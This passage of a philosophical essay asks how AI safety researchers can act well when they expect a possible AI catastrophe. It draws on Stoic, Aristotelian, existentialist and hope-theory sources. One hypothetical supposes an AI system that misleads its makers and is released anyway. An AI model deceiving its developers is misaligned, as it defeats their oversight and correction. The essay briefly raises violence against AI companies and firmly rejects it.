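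Delaying a catastrophe by a month can count as an achievement even if everyone still dies. Doctors also only postpone death, and nobody thinks a heart operation was pointless because the patient died twenty years later. If Scheffler's conjecture is right, the extra month would be worth less to people who knew the catastrophe was coming. But most people don't expect an AI catastrophe and would spend the month much like any other.

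Delay is still no substitute for survival. If we count only people now alive and again assume each has 40 years left to live, a guaranteed month is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. Counting future generations would make survival worth far more, but it would add nothing to the value of a month that ends in extinction. A delay can also improve the odds of survival if researchers use the time well, and that benefit would come on top of the 670 million life-years.

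The main argument against delay is that advanced AI might save lives, for example by curing diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. Suppose safe AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived and give each person another 40 years. A month's delay would then lose 200 million life-years if the AI turned out to be safe. The table compares this loss with the benefit of delay, assuming the delay doesn't change the risk.

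| Chance of catastrophe | Average life-years gained by a month's delay | Average life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 million | 190 million |
| 23% | 154 million | 154 million |
| 95% | 633 million | 10 million |

On these assumptions, delay is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 23 percent. If safe AI would give each person another thousand years, the threshold rises to about 88 percent. The argument has force against an optimist who wants to delay AI only for the sake of the extra month. It is much weaker against someone who expects catastrophe, because people would not receive AI's cures if it killed everyone. Even for that person, any lives that weaker systems would have saved before the catastrophe reduce the benefit of delay.

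Numbers this large could tempt someone to do something terrible to gain a few more weeks. The calculation counts only delays that happen, and Yudkowsky has argued that attacking a company or its executives would not produce one. Lewis would have refused even if it did, because he wrote that people should never put survival first, "not even the survival of our species", and that survival was worth having only by honorable and merciful means. He also thought that nothing was more likely to destroy a species than a determination to survive by any means.

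## Acting well whatever the outcome: Stoic and virtue-based grounds

Lewis ranked honorable conduct above survival. The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, went further and held that acting well is the only good. If they were right, a catastrophe could not make a researcher's work pointless, because the work's value would not depend on its result.

### The archer

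Cicero's *De Finibus*, a dialogue from 45 BC, contains one of the best surviving accounts of Stoic ethics. The speaker in its third book, the Roman senator Cato, argues that only virtue makes a life good and only vice makes it bad. Health, wealth and freedom from pain make no difference to whether someone lives well, so the Stoics called them "indifferent". They still thought health worth choosing over disease, and called it a "preferred" indifferent, while disease and poverty were "dispreferred" ones. Zeno, the school's founder, compared virtue to a king and health to a high-ranking courtier. He took the word "preferred" from royal courts, where it described courtiers who had been promoted and was never used of the king.

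By this scheme, humanity's survival would be a preferred indifferent. A Stoic would have excellent reasons to work for it, but would also say that someone who worked well and failed had still lived a good life.

Cato's example of an archer shows how someone can pursue both virtue and survival without having two ultimate goals. The archer wants to hit a mark and has to do everything possible to aim straight. Making that effort is the archer's ultimate end, while hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". In *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, Sellars traces the comparison to an earlier Stoic, Antipater, and explains that the archer's happiness does not depend on hitting the mark because other things also affect where the arrow lands.

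Cato then qualifies the comparison by saying that wisdom is more like acting or dancing, where the performance is itself the goal, than like medicine or seamanship. He adds that a virtuous action is right from the moment it begins, whether or not it succeeds.

### What is up to us

The most famous version of this idea comes from Epictetus, a former slave who taught in the early second century. *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* opens by distinguishing what is up to us (our opinions, pursuits, desires and aversions) from what is not (our bodies, property, reputation and rank). Epictetus warns that people who treat the second group as their own will be frustrated and will blame gods and men. Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control* points out his second warning, that people who chase both kinds of thing may fail to get even what is in their control.

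An alignment researcher can't control whether humanity survives but might influence it. The passage would therefore be poor advice for them if it meant ignoring whatever they can't control, as modern readers often assume. Living Stoicism (2023) compares translations and warns that "up to us", "in our power" and "control" don't mean quite the same thing.

Epictetus's examples show that he wasn't telling people to stop caring how things go. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, a chapter of his *Discourses*, he compares life to a game of dice. Players can't choose the throw, but they can use it carefully and skillfully. In a ball game, nobody thinks the ball is good or bad, yet good players concentrate on throwing and catching it, and anxious ones play badly. He admits that it is hard to combine the care of someone who minds about a thing with the steadiness of someone who doesn't.

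Epictetus also describes a voyage in which a passenger can choose the captain, the crew and the day of sailing. If a storm comes, handling the ship is the captain's job. If the ship starts to sink, all the passenger can do is drown without screaming or blaming God. He adds that a person is part of a larger whole, as an hour is part of a day, and that a foot must sometimes step in mud, or even be cut off, for the good of the body.

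This last consolation works less well for extinction, which would destroy all of humanity and not just a part. The early Stoics expected fire to consume the world periodically, but they believed that a benevolent god had arranged this and that the world would begin again. Someone who doesn't share that belief can still follow Epictetus's advice about playing carefully, but needs another reason to be calm about losing.

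### The reserve clause

In *On Benefits*, a first-century work about giving and gratitude, Seneca discusses whether to help people who may be ungrateful. He says that nobody can guarantee a sower a harvest or a soldier victory, and that people who waited for certainty would never do anything. A wise person therefore begins everything with the proviso "If nothing shall occur to the contrary," which scholars call the reserve clause.

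Interpreters disagree about where the Stoic reservation "unless fate prevents it" belongs. On one common reading, it is part of the aim. A wise person wants to be healthy unless fate prevents it, and this wish can't be frustrated, because either the person is healthy or fate has prevented it. In *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, Brennan (2000) argues that such an aim would be useless. The Stoics thought that fate determines everything, so "I will be healthy unless fate prevents it" is true whatever anyone does, and gives nobody a reason to eat dinner or keep away from cliffs.

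Brennan instead places the clause in the wise person's belief about what will happen. The wise person simply tries to be healthy, while believing "I will be healthy, unless something prevents it." Failure then won't come as a surprise, and the person will find it easier to stop wanting something that has become impossible. Brennan supports this with another passage from Seneca, who wrote that even when things don't go as the wise person wished, they go as he thought they might.

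On this reading, a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 5 percent can keep that forecast and still try as hard as someone who expects to succeed. The other reading makes it easy for her to deceive herself, because if her aim is "to make AI safe, unless the companies refuse to listen", she achieves it as soon as they refuse.

One part of the doctrine is harder to adopt. On Brennan's account, a wise person who falls ill stops wanting to be well and starts wanting to be ill, because a wise god has willed the illness. A researcher who doesn't believe in such a god could accept that a catastrophe was now unavoidable, but would have no reason to want it.

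The clause also allows people to change their plans. Seneca would go out to supper in cold weather because he had promised to, but not if it was snowing. He said every such commitment has unspoken conditions, including "if I am able" and that keeping it is right. The second condition matters for anyone tempted by desperate acts, since a Stoic who could save the world only by doing wrong would no longer be bound by a commitment to save it.

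### A warning that nobody acts on

Suppose a researcher who builds tests for deception finds that a new system is misleading its makers. She tells her managers, and they release the system anyway. A Stoic would ask whether she had checked the result, explained it clearly and taken it to someone with the authority to act while there was still time. If so, she acted well regardless of what her managers decided.

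But aiming as well as possible includes what she does next. The emperor Marcus Aurelius referred to the reserve clause five times in his *Meditations*, according to *Action with a reserve clause in Marcus Aurelius* (Robertson, 2013). In Brennan's translation, he told himself to try to persuade people who wouldn't cooperate, and to act even against their wishes when justice required it. If they stopped him by force, he would use the obstacle to practice some other virtue. The researcher might go to the company's board or to a regulator. Epictetus's passenger says "my part is done" only after choosing the ship with care, so a researcher who says it after one ignored email is probably saying it too soon.

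Yudkowsky would also give her credit for a warning that could have worked. His standard differs from the Stoic one when careful work does harm. If she publishes a method after weighing the risks sensibly, and it unexpectedly speeds up dangerous AI, she has lowered humanity's log-odds of survival but has still acted well in the Stoic sense. The standards also differ if survival is impossible. No action could then add dignity in Yudkowsky's sense, but a Stoic could still act well, probably by looking after other people.

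### Why aim at something indifferent?

Ancient critics found the archer absurd. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that no skill is about itself. Medicine is about health, he pointed out, and navigation is about steering ships (Klein 2014, *Of Archery and Virtue*). If wisdom is the skill of living, it too must be about something outside itself. Plutarch, in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, asked how the Stoics could claim to follow nature while calling all natural things indifferent. He also mocked the idea of an archer who does everything possible in order to have done everything possible, rather than to hit the target.

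Cicero's Cato gives a partial reply. Aristo, a dissident Stoic, held that there were no differences at all among indifferent things, and Cato says this would throw life into confusion and leave wisdom without a function. If some indifferent things are preferred to others, a wise person has a basis for choosing. This explains how a Stoic makes decisions, but not why choosing well should matter so much if the things chosen are indifferent.

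Klein thinks the Stoics' better answer came from games. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a golf ball being in a hole has no value, but getting it there in one stroke from 220 yards may be a valuable achievement. The golfer has to aim at the hole, or there would be no game. So Carneades was right that a skill needs an external target, but the target doesn't have to be what makes the skill worth exercising.

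This answers Carneades, but it describes AI safety poorly. Golfers invented the hole to have something to aim at, while people took up alignment research because they thought unaligned AI would do great harm. Their work resembles medicine, which is valuable mainly because health is. Klein agrees that medicine fits the Stoic view badly. Most patients would prefer a doctor who wants them to live, but he says the Stoic doctor should do everything in her power to cure a patient without desiring the cure, because desiring it would mean mistaking it for a good.

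A researcher can judge herself by her aim without accepting that only virtue is good. Klein describes Aristotle's older distinction between the end of medicine, which is health, and its function, which is to promote health as far as possible. A doctor who treats an incurable patient properly has still done her job when the patient dies, but she has also lost something that mattered. Similarly, a researcher could say that she did her job well and that extinction would still be a terrible loss. This view offers less peace of mind than Stoicism, but she doesn't have to believe that billions of deaths are neither good nor bad.

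Lawrence Becker tried to bring the two positions closer in *A New Stoicism* (1998). He dropped the benevolent god and replaced "follow nature" with "follow the facts". He treated virtue as the perfection of agency, meaning the ability to weigh everything relevant, decide, and carry out one's projects. He thought people who are very good at this will form deep attachments and care how their projects turn out. He also included an "axiom of futility", which rules out direct attempts to do the impossible. Success is still possible at 5 percent odds, so the axiom would permit the researcher's work, but it wouldn't let her pretend that a hopeless project was worth doing for its own sake.

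Becker still ranked excellent agency above everything else because every other project depends on it. But every project also depends on breathing, and people don't conclude that breathing is the purpose of life. His version of Stoicism is easier to live with than the ancient one, but his argument for putting virtue first is no more likely to persuade someone who mainly wants humanity to survive.

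### Would a contented archer shoot worse?

People who are satisfied with trying may try less, a complaint Turner made about dignity. William Irvine recommended an attitude much like the archer's in *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009). He suggested that tennis players aim to play their best rather than to win. He thought they would give up little, because playing their best is also the best way to win.

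In theory, the archer example withstands the complaint. Cicero's archer has to do everything possible to aim straight, so one who skips practice or ignores the wind has failed, even if a lucky gust carries the arrow to the target. Epictetus took the same view of trials. Most people congratulate a defendant who is acquitted, but a good judge of character won't if the defendant behaved badly to get off. This standard is stricter than judging by results, because a person can get the result they wanted and still fail.

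Archers have an advantage over researchers because they can see where their arrows land. Suppose an archer believes that gusts of wind spoil one shot in five and that all other well-aimed shots hit. If that's right, the chance of ten well-aimed shots all missing is about one in ten million. After ten misses, the archer should stop blaming the wind and suspect their aim. Results are evidence of how well someone is aiming, even if they aren't the measure of success.

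Nobody can repeat the attempt to survive superintelligence, so a researcher needs more immediate goals where she can tell if she has failed. She can have a colleague hide deceptive behavior in a system, then count how often her test misses it. After a meeting, she can ask managers to explain her warning back to her. If she avoids such checks, she has no good reason to believe she is doing her best.

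The standard of doing everything possible can also be too harsh. A researcher could nearly always have worked another hour, so she could fail it every day. Seneca's "if I am able" allows for rest, because people can't do careful work for years without sleep and holidays.

### Courage without hope

Aristotle gives a reason for holding firm that doesn't require treating death as indifferent. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (3.6), he writes that death is the most frightening thing, and that courage in the full sense belongs to people who face a noble death without fear, above all in battle. In a storm at sea, he adds, experienced sailors stay confident because they expect to get through it, while the brave person is unafraid despite having given up hope of rescue and hating the thought of dying this way.

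Aristotle doesn't count fearlessness while drowning at sea as the fullest kind of courage. He thinks people show courage where they can put up a defense or where dying is noble, and neither is true of drowning passengers. Someone who learns of an approaching catastrophe and can do nothing about it is like those passengers. An alignment researcher is closer to a soldier, even if the odds are terrible, because there is still something to defend and a way to defend it.

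Two chapters later, Aristotle warns against mistaking confidence for courage. Cheerful people who have won many times look brave but run away when things go badly, and he compares them to drunks. Professional soldiers may also flee once they see they are outnumbered, while citizens who think flight disgraceful stay and die. This is a reason not to rely entirely on optimism, since a researcher who works only because she expects to win may stop when her forecast changes. But Aristotle also thought courage needs judgment about what is worth the risk. He did not admire people who welcomed death to escape poverty or heartbreak, and would not have admired someone who kept working on a useless project only to look brave.

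J. R. R. Tolkien found a starker form of courage in the old literature of northern Europe. In a 1936 lecture on *Beowulf*, he quoted the scholar W. P. Ker on the Norse gods, who will fight the monsters at the end of the world and lose. Ker wrote that the gods are on the right side, though not the winning one, and that they think "defeat is no refutation". Losing to stronger monsters doesn't show that the gods were wrong to fight. A researcher can accept this without believing in gods or fate. If AI kills everyone, trying to prevent it won't have been shown to be foolish. The Jewish fighters of the Warsaw ghetto are a real example of people who resisted without expecting to win.

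Seneca had reached a similar conclusion. He wrote that people say the three hundred Fabii, members of a Roman clan killed in battle, were slaughtered, but nobody says they were conquered. He also said that the Spartans barred their young men from contests in which the loser had to admit defeat, but that anyone can avoid that kind of defeat by never giving up the will to win.

Tolkien knew that this attitude could go wrong. In 1953 he published a short play about the Battle of Maldon, where Vikings defeated an English army in 991, with an essay on the old poem about the battle. The English commander, Beorhtnoth, held a narrow causeway that the Vikings couldn't force, but he let them cross so that the fight would be fair, and lost. His followers fought on around his body, knowing they would die. Tolkien admired the followers but blamed Beorhtnoth, whose job was to defend the country, for giving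 up a strong position out of pride. He thought that northern courage was always mixed with the wish for a good name, and that without that wish, courage would lead people to face death only when they had to.

Researchers who picture themselves in a last stand run the same risk. They may prefer a heroic project to a dull one that would help more, or treat a hopeless position as proof of their virtue. Extinction would leave nobody to remember them as heroes, but they can still want to look heroic to their friends today.

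### Integrity and the good person

Some people's reasons depend more on who they are than on courage. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job, so the weapons may arrive sooner. Williams objected to any theory on which this fact alone makes it obvious that George should take the job, because such a theory would require him to treat his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

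A researcher might refuse to help build more powerful AI for the same reason, even if a company could replace her within a week. Integrity can explain why she should not do that work herself, but it helps less in deciding what to do instead. It can also become self-indulgent if she cares more about staying blameless than about the people she might have protected.

AI safety writers use reasons like these, though usually alongside an argument about the odds. Examples include Duncan Sabien's *A Way to Be Okay* (2023) and Yudkowsky's remark that the prospect of failure would not make him give up his ethics. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom asks, "How does a good person live in such times?" and answers that a good person wouldn't quit and retire to the countryside.

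Bloom's reason for continuing is partly un-Stoic. He isn't certain enough of doom to stop, and he thinks the future could be so good that even a small chance of it is worth working for. He says that consequences determine what is virtuous, but that people find it easier to think about virtue than to calculate consequences. For him, "a good person keeps trying" is a convenient summary of an argument about expected value. If he became certain that nothing could help, that argument would no longer give him a reason to keep trying, and he might have to reconsider moving to the countryside. Beorhtnoth's followers kept fighting after they knew they had lost, so their reason didn't depend on a chance of success.

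## Acting without hope: absurdist and existentialist answers

Beorhtnoth's followers fought for a lord they had promised to serve, and the Stoics trusted that a wise god had arranged the world. Albert Camus, a French writer born in Algeria, asked how people should live if they have nothing like that to rely on. He wrote his essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* in 1940, the year Germany defeated France, and published it in 1942. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a rock up a mountain forever, and it rolls back down each time he reaches the top. In the closing chapter, Camus calls him the absurd hero, who strains his whole being "toward accomplishing nothing".

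### Why Camus refused both suicide and faith

Camus starts from the everyday meaning of "absurd". A man who attacks machine guns with a sword is acting absurdly because of the gap between what he intends and what he will meet, and the wider the gap, the more absurd the act. Camus then applies the word to human life. People badly want the world to make sense, but they find no meaning in it that they can understand, and Camus calls this clash the absurd.

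This clash doesn't depend on p(doom). Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 99 percent faces the same silence as someone who puts it at 5 percent, and solving alignment would not end it. The pessimist may also be poorly equipped for the task, like the man with the sword, but that is a separate problem that better tools would help with.

Camus asked whether someone who sees life this way has a reason to go on living. He argued that if the absurd is real, an honest person must not escape it by getting rid of either side of the clash. Suicide gets rid of the person who makes the demand, while a religious believer pretends that the silence is an answer. He accused the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard and the Russian philosopher Lev Shestov of making this "leap", which he called "philosophical suicide", because both admitted that reason fails to explain the world and then treated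 the failure as a way to God.

The argument is flawed because people can honestly accept a painful truth and still try to relieve the pain. A man with a toothache can see a dentist without lying about his tooth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Camus* remarks that Camus "asserted rather than argued" many of his main ideas, and this seems to be one of them. He also conceded that people rarely kill themselves as a result of reflection, so his essay can't replace help from a friend or a doctor for someone considering suicide.

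The objection does not defeat a more modest rule, which Camus stated as "seeking what is true is not seeking what is desirable" and which Bloom follows. The hope Camus attacked was mainly hope for another life, or for some great idea that would give this one its meaning. A researcher can accept that criticism and still estimate the chance that her test for deception will work.

### Revolt, freedom and passion

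Revolt, one of three consequences Camus drew from the absurd, meant keeping the clash in view every day and refusing to be reconciled to it, certain of a crushing fate but not resigned to it. He was most interested in Sisyphus's walk back down the mountain, when Sisyphus knows what is waiting for him and scorns it. *The Myth of Sisyphus* ends with the claim that "the struggle itself toward the heights is enough to fill a man's heart".

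Camus used "freedom" to mean no longer living for the future. People who expect to become an engineer or a father arrange their lives to suit that role and stop noticing that they could do something else. Those who no longer count on a future have more choices in the present. A researcher might stop choosing projects to advance a career she doesn't expect to have. But she might also stop looking after her health or savings, which she will need if humanity survives.

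Passion meant living as much as possible, with as much awareness as possible. Camus wrote that "what counts is not the best living but the most living". He thought that two people who live equally long have the same amount of experience available to them, and that nothing, not even depth of feeling, can make up for an early death. Wheaton College's *Camus on the Sense and Role of the Absurd* rightly calls this ideal "rather anemic". It gives each person a strong reason to dread an AI catastrophe, but no reason to protect anyone else from one.

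Camus set aside all judgments about better and worse ways to live. He held that a post-office clerk is the equal of a conqueror if both are fully aware, and that a person can be virtuous "through a whim". He denied that the absurd gives anyone a reason to commit crimes, but people usually want more than that from an ethic. In his preface to the English translation, *The Myth of Sisyphus and Other Essays* (1955), he said he had moved beyond several of the essay's positions.

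### What *The Plague* adds

In Camus's novel *The Plague* (1947), an epidemic cuts off the Algerian city of Oran, and Dr. Bernard Rieux spends months treating patients he mostly can't save. His friend Tarrou points out that his victories will never last. Rieux agrees, and says the plague means "a never-ending defeat" for him, but he sees no reason to stop fighting it. Unlike Sisyphus, Rieux has people to help. He wants his patients to live, and he would be fighting the plague whether or not the universe had a meaning.

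He doesn't think this makes him a hero. He tells Rambert, a journalist trapped in the city, that the only way to fight a plague is common decency, which for him means doing his job. Aronson (2021), in *Notes to Albert Camus*, points out that a newer translation has "honesty" where the 1948 one has "decency". The narrator also declines to overpraise the volunteers who form sanitary teams, since nobody congratulates a teacher for teaching that two and two make four. If the story must have a hero, he proposes Grand, an obscure clerk who keeps the teams' records after work. This view of heroism is a useful correction for anyone who, like Beorhtnoth, prefers a glorious position to a sensible one.

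The characters in the novel also have each other, whereas the essay treats suicide as a problem for one person thinking alone. Early in the novel, a man attempts suicide and his neighbor, Grand, saves him. The PLEA's *Camus and the Meaning of Life* connects this scene with the essay's opening question. Later, Rambert spends weeks arranging to escape to the woman he loves. Rieux tells him there is nothing shameful in choosing happiness, but Rambert finally stays because he would be ashamed to be happy by himself, without anyone having to prove that he is obliged to.

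The plague does end, as a serum that had failed for months begins to work and deaths fall for reasons nobody fully understands. Tarrou is among the last to die, and Rieux knows the disease could return. His "never-ending defeat" is doctors' long struggle against death, in which some patients recover and a city survives its epidemic. A failed attempt to prevent extinction might leave no survivors, so Rieux's work offers a consolation that AI safety research may not.

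### Sartre: committing oneself without counting on success

Jean-Paul Sartre gave a lecture in Paris on October 29, 1945, to answer critics who thought his philosophy would leave people despairing and idle. In the published version, *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he argued that there is no God and no fixed human nature, so people become what they make of themselves by acting.

Sartre kept the word "despair" but used it in a mild sense, to mean that people should rely only on what depends on their own will and on the probabilities that make their action feasible. Someone expecting a friend by train, for example, can reasonably assume that the train will run. Sartre would also count on comrades in a group whose movements he knew. He would not count on the goodness of strangers, or on later generations to finish his work, because after his death people might choose fascism. He would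 commit himself anyway, following an old saying that "one need not hope in order to undertake one's work".

Sartre's advice suits work with a 5 percent chance of success well, and it doesn't require ignoring the odds. The researcher needs some reason to think her test could catch a deceptive system, but she can build it without believing that her managers will listen or that rival companies will wait. The advice is harder to follow when the work is persuading strangers. Someone campaigning for a treaty has to think constantly about what foreign governments are likely to do, so for her the advice means not taking their cooperation for granted.

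Sartre also said that a person is "nothing else but the sum of his actions". On this view, Proust's genius is the books he wrote, and nobody earns credit for books they would have written with more leisure. Similarly, a researcher gets credit for the warnings she gave, but not for being someone who would have solved alignment with ten more years.

During the war, one of Sartre's students had to choose between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and leaving to join the Free French. Staying would certainly help her. Joining the Free French would serve a far larger cause, but he might end up stuck in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose". A researcher who could spend the year with a sick parent or on a project with poor odds has much the same choice.

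Sartre thought no moral system could settle the matter, and neither could advice, because people who pick an adviser already half know what they will hear. Someone thinking of leaving AI safety will probably get different answers from a colleague at a safety institute and a friend who has left the field. Sartre did suggest asking what would happen if everyone did the same. That test works better for deciding whether to lie than for choosing a project, since nobody would want every researcher to choose the same one.

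Sartre's full views were more complicated than *Existentialism is a Humanism* suggests. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the text is a stenographer's record, and the preface to the 1996 French edition warns against reading it as a definitive statement.

### De Beauvoir on failure and sacrifice

In *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, Simone de Beauvoir (1947) answered the complaint that existentialists regard life as a game already lost. She argued that there could be no ethics without failure, because a being that couldn't fail would never need to ask what it ought to do, and that people can win only because they can also lose.

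Simone de Beauvoir preferred to call life ambiguous rather than absurd, because calling it absurd denies that it can ever have a meaning. In her view, life can have a meaning, but that meaning is never settled and people have to keep winning it.

Simone de Beauvoir called it "stupid" to persist in an effort that can't succeed, like beating one's fist against a stone wall, but she also thought resignation was about the saddest of virtues. In her view, a Stoic who finds a door locked and decides not to want it open keeps his freedom only by emptying it of content. She admired the way Van Gogh, when he was ill, accepted that he might never paint again. Painting had been his way of living and communicating with people, and he could look for another. MIRI did something similar when it gave up most of its alignment research and began campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

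De Beauvoir would have found it hard to imagine Sisyphus happy. She thought no punishment was more hateful than pointless work, such as emptying and filling the same ditch. She mentioned unemployed Italians who revolted in 1946 because they were made to break stones that nobody needed. In her view, revolt stays abstract until people give it content through action, such as escape or political struggle. De Beauvoir's argument would not encourage a researcher to continue a project she has concluded is useless.

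Much of the book is about what people do to each other for a cause. De Beauvoir noticed that the number of victims is always finite while the benefits of a cause seem endless, so almost any sacrifice can look small by comparison. Anyone who weighs the whole future of humanity against the people in front of them can reason the same way. She answered that if each individual counts for nothing, then so does a collection of them.

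Simone de Beauvoir told a story about a young invalid who wept because she had to leave her home and her work. Someone said to her, "Get cured. The rest has no importance." The young woman asked what good it was to get cured if nothing had any importance. A researcher who hears that sleep, friends and family don't matter next to the survival of humanity could ask the same question, because these things are a large part of what she is trying to save.

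The story doesn't show that future people don't matter, and de Beauvoir herself thought it logical to save ten people rather than one. She rejected using a distant, uncertain paradise to excuse present cruelty. Preventing the deaths of people now alive is a much nearer goal.

Writing soon after the German occupation, she held that people sometimes have to kill oppressors and even those who serve them. She saw doubt as the safeguard, writing that the tyrant is sure of his aims, while a person of good will keeps asking whether the sacrifices contradict the purpose. That question would restrain some zealots, but others would answer it wrongly. Yudkowsky's decision in advance to refuse such violence is safer, because it doesn't depend on a desperate person judging well in the moment.

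### Nagel's case for irony

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought Camus had misunderstood the absurd and made too much fuss about it. In *The Absurd* (1971), he began with the common complaint that nothing people do now will matter in a million years. He replied that if this is so, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. This is a good answer to Lewis's argument about the stars burning out.

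One of Nagel's examples of an absurd situation is a man whose trousers fall down while he is being knighted. He thought human life is absurd in a similar way, because people can't help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see that whatever they are serious about rests on assumptions they can't justify. A mouse can't step back, so its life isn't absurd. Nagel thought this conflict is within people, so no change in the universe would remove it. If people learned that other creatures were raising humanity for food, they would have a role in a larger plan, but they could still ask why that should matter to them.

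He therefore saw nothing to be defiant about. He called Camus's attitude "romantic and slightly self-pitying", and argued that if nothing matters, then the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either, so people can return to their lives with irony instead of heroism or despair. The charge of self-pity has some support in Camus's essay, where a "conqueror" who fights for lost causes admits to pitying himself and calls this the only compassion he finds acceptable.

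Irony can help a researcher take herself less seriously. She can see that it is funny to spend an afternoon choosing fonts for a slide about human extinction, and still finish the slide. But Nagel was writing about a doubt that applies to every human purpose, and irony about that doubt doesn't make her ordinary fear that people she loves will die any less serious.

His complaint about Camus has similar limits. It works against someone who shakes a fist at the universe, which can't notice. It is much weaker against Rieux, who has patients to see, or against a researcher who refuses to drop a finding when her manager tells her to, since the manager can change his mind.

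### If the rock might stay at the top

Unlike Sisyphus, a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 5 percent is not certain to fail. If each push had a 5 percent chance of leaving the rock at the top, Sisyphus would have a better than even chance of finishing within fourteen pushes, which would be an ordinary reason to keep going. He would also have a reason to study the slope, try another route and look for something to wedge under the rock. Camus's Sisyphus doesn't need to do any of this, and a researcher who copies his contentment may forget to. She needs to take even more care than a Sisyphus who can keep trying, because on Yudkowsky's account humanity gets only one try that counts.

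Several of these ideas apply equally well whether the chance of success is 5 percent or zero. In either case, a person can start work without expecting it to succeed, refuse comforting beliefs, become absorbed in the task, and be loyal to the people doing it with them. But Camus made certainty of defeat part of his definition of revolt, so a researcher who believes the chance is 5 percent would have to convince herself it is zero to feel the full force of revolt. That would be as dishonest as convincing herself it is 50 percent. His conqueror's liking for lost causes is risky for the same reason, even though the conqueror adds that victory would be desirable.

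The comparison with disease also has a limit. De Beauvoir thought that people endure an earthquake but have to take sides in a war, because other people are waging it. Rieux has nobody to negotiate with, but the people at AI companies could decide to build something else, and governments could make them. Someone who treats an AI catastrophe as a natural disaster will therefore overlook some of the best ways to prevent it.

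Revolt is a poor guide to choosing between plans. Suppose that checking a company's safety tests for errors would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5 to 6 percent, while a lonely vigil outside its offices would raise it from 5 to 5.1 percent. The vigil expresses defiance at least as well, and probably better. Rieux would readily choose to check the tests, because he cares how many people live. He decides what to do each morning based on his concern for his patients and evidence about what helps them. Defiance may explain how he can keep doing it after months of funerals.

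Revolt might at least rule out some plans. In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus argued that people who rebel against injustice appeal to a worth they share with everyone else, and so contradict themselves if they treat others as worthless. *How Camus and Sartre Split Up* describes the book as a defense of limits, moderation and "calculated risk". A researcher who accepted those limits would not lie to the public or attack an executive. She would still have dozens of decent projects to choose from and would have to compare them by what they are likely to achieve.

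## Practising hope without expecting success

Camus attacked hope for another life or for some great cause, but his work has also inspired a defense of a humbler hope. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, van der Lugt argues that optimism about the climate may have become a vice, and that people need hope that doesn't depend on it. The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025) quotes her praise for Camus's philosophy of action, "stripped from any confidence of victory". First Things' *Hope Without God?* calls the phrase "hopeful pessimism" "a confusing lexical cul-de-sac" and complains that she treats hope and optimism as the same thing. Whether someone can hope while expecting to fail depends partly on what hope is.

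### What hope adds to a wish

On the standard philosophical account, people hope for something if they want it and think it possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) contrasts this with optimism, which also requires thinking the outcome more likely than not. A researcher who gives humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving can therefore hope for survival without being an optimist. Nearly all versions of the account set no minimum probability, so she could also hope at 0.1 percent.

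The definition is too broad, because it fits people in despair equally well. The philosopher Ariel Meirav used the example of Andy and Red, two prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption* who both want to escape and both put the chance at one in a thousand. As *Hope and Agency* retells it, Red stresses the odds while Andy stresses that escape is possible, and only Andy hopes.

Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, thinks hope also requires mental imagery. A fan who would love to see Lana Del Rey perform nearby but never thinks about it isn't hoping for a concert. People who hope spend time picturing what they want, and this can help them notice ways to get it. A researcher who imagines a company acting on her warning might realize that she doesn't know who there could halt a release, and find out. But people in despair can also picture what they want, often vividly. Bovens also warns that hoping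 makes wishful thinking harder to resist. Hoping to jump a creek can help someone jump it, and people then half believe that hoping for sunshine will help bring it about.

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) compares hope to precaution. Homeowners are often advised to plan as if building work will cost $110,000, even if they believe the builder's price of $100,000. Pettit thinks people with serious hope do the reverse, and act as if what they want will happen or has a good chance of happening. This protects them from losing heart and from changing course with every piece of news. He says that a 10 percent chance can depress people so much that they try less and lower the chance further. Hope lets them give success "the 10 percent chance it really has".

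Adrienne Martin's account of hope begins with two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug that has a 1 percent chance of helping them. According to Stonestreet's review of Martin's 2014 book, *How We Hope*, the two want a cure equally and accept the same odds, but Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1 percent. Martin thinks Bess hopes more because she treats the small chance as a "license" to let her desire for a cure count as a reason for making plans and keeping her spirits up. What a 1 percent chance justifies depends on what else a person cares about. It might justify joining the trial but not spending the family's savings on a celebration.

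### Can people act "as if" without fooling themselves?

Speakers at gatherings of people worried about AI have raised the concern that Pettit tried to answer. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for one such gathering, Speyer considers the argument that people in a hopeless position have nothing to lose by "forced optimism". He replies that they could lose their last chance to enjoy life and their commitment to truth, which he thinks is incompatible with any forced view.

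Pettit denies that hope requires self-deception. Homeowners who budget for $110,000 can admit that they expect to pay $100,000, and a hopeful person can be equally open about the odds. That seems right for someone who only needs the energy to start work. A researcher can tell a colleague that she puts the odds at 5 percent and still write her report as carefully as if she expected people to read it.

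She will go wrong if she also uses the hopeful assumption to choose her plan. Suppose a month spent on a report for her managers has a 10 percent chance of getting them to act. If she splits the month between the managers and a regulator, the managers have an 8 percent chance of acting and the regulator 6 percent. If these are independent, splitting is the better plan, with a 13.5 percent chance that somebody acts. But suppose she plans as if a full month on the report had a 90 percent chance of working, and scales up the 8 percent to 72 to match. Splitting then seems to give only 74 percent, so she spends the whole month on the report. She can make this mistake without believing the 90 percent figure, because using it to compare the plans is enough.

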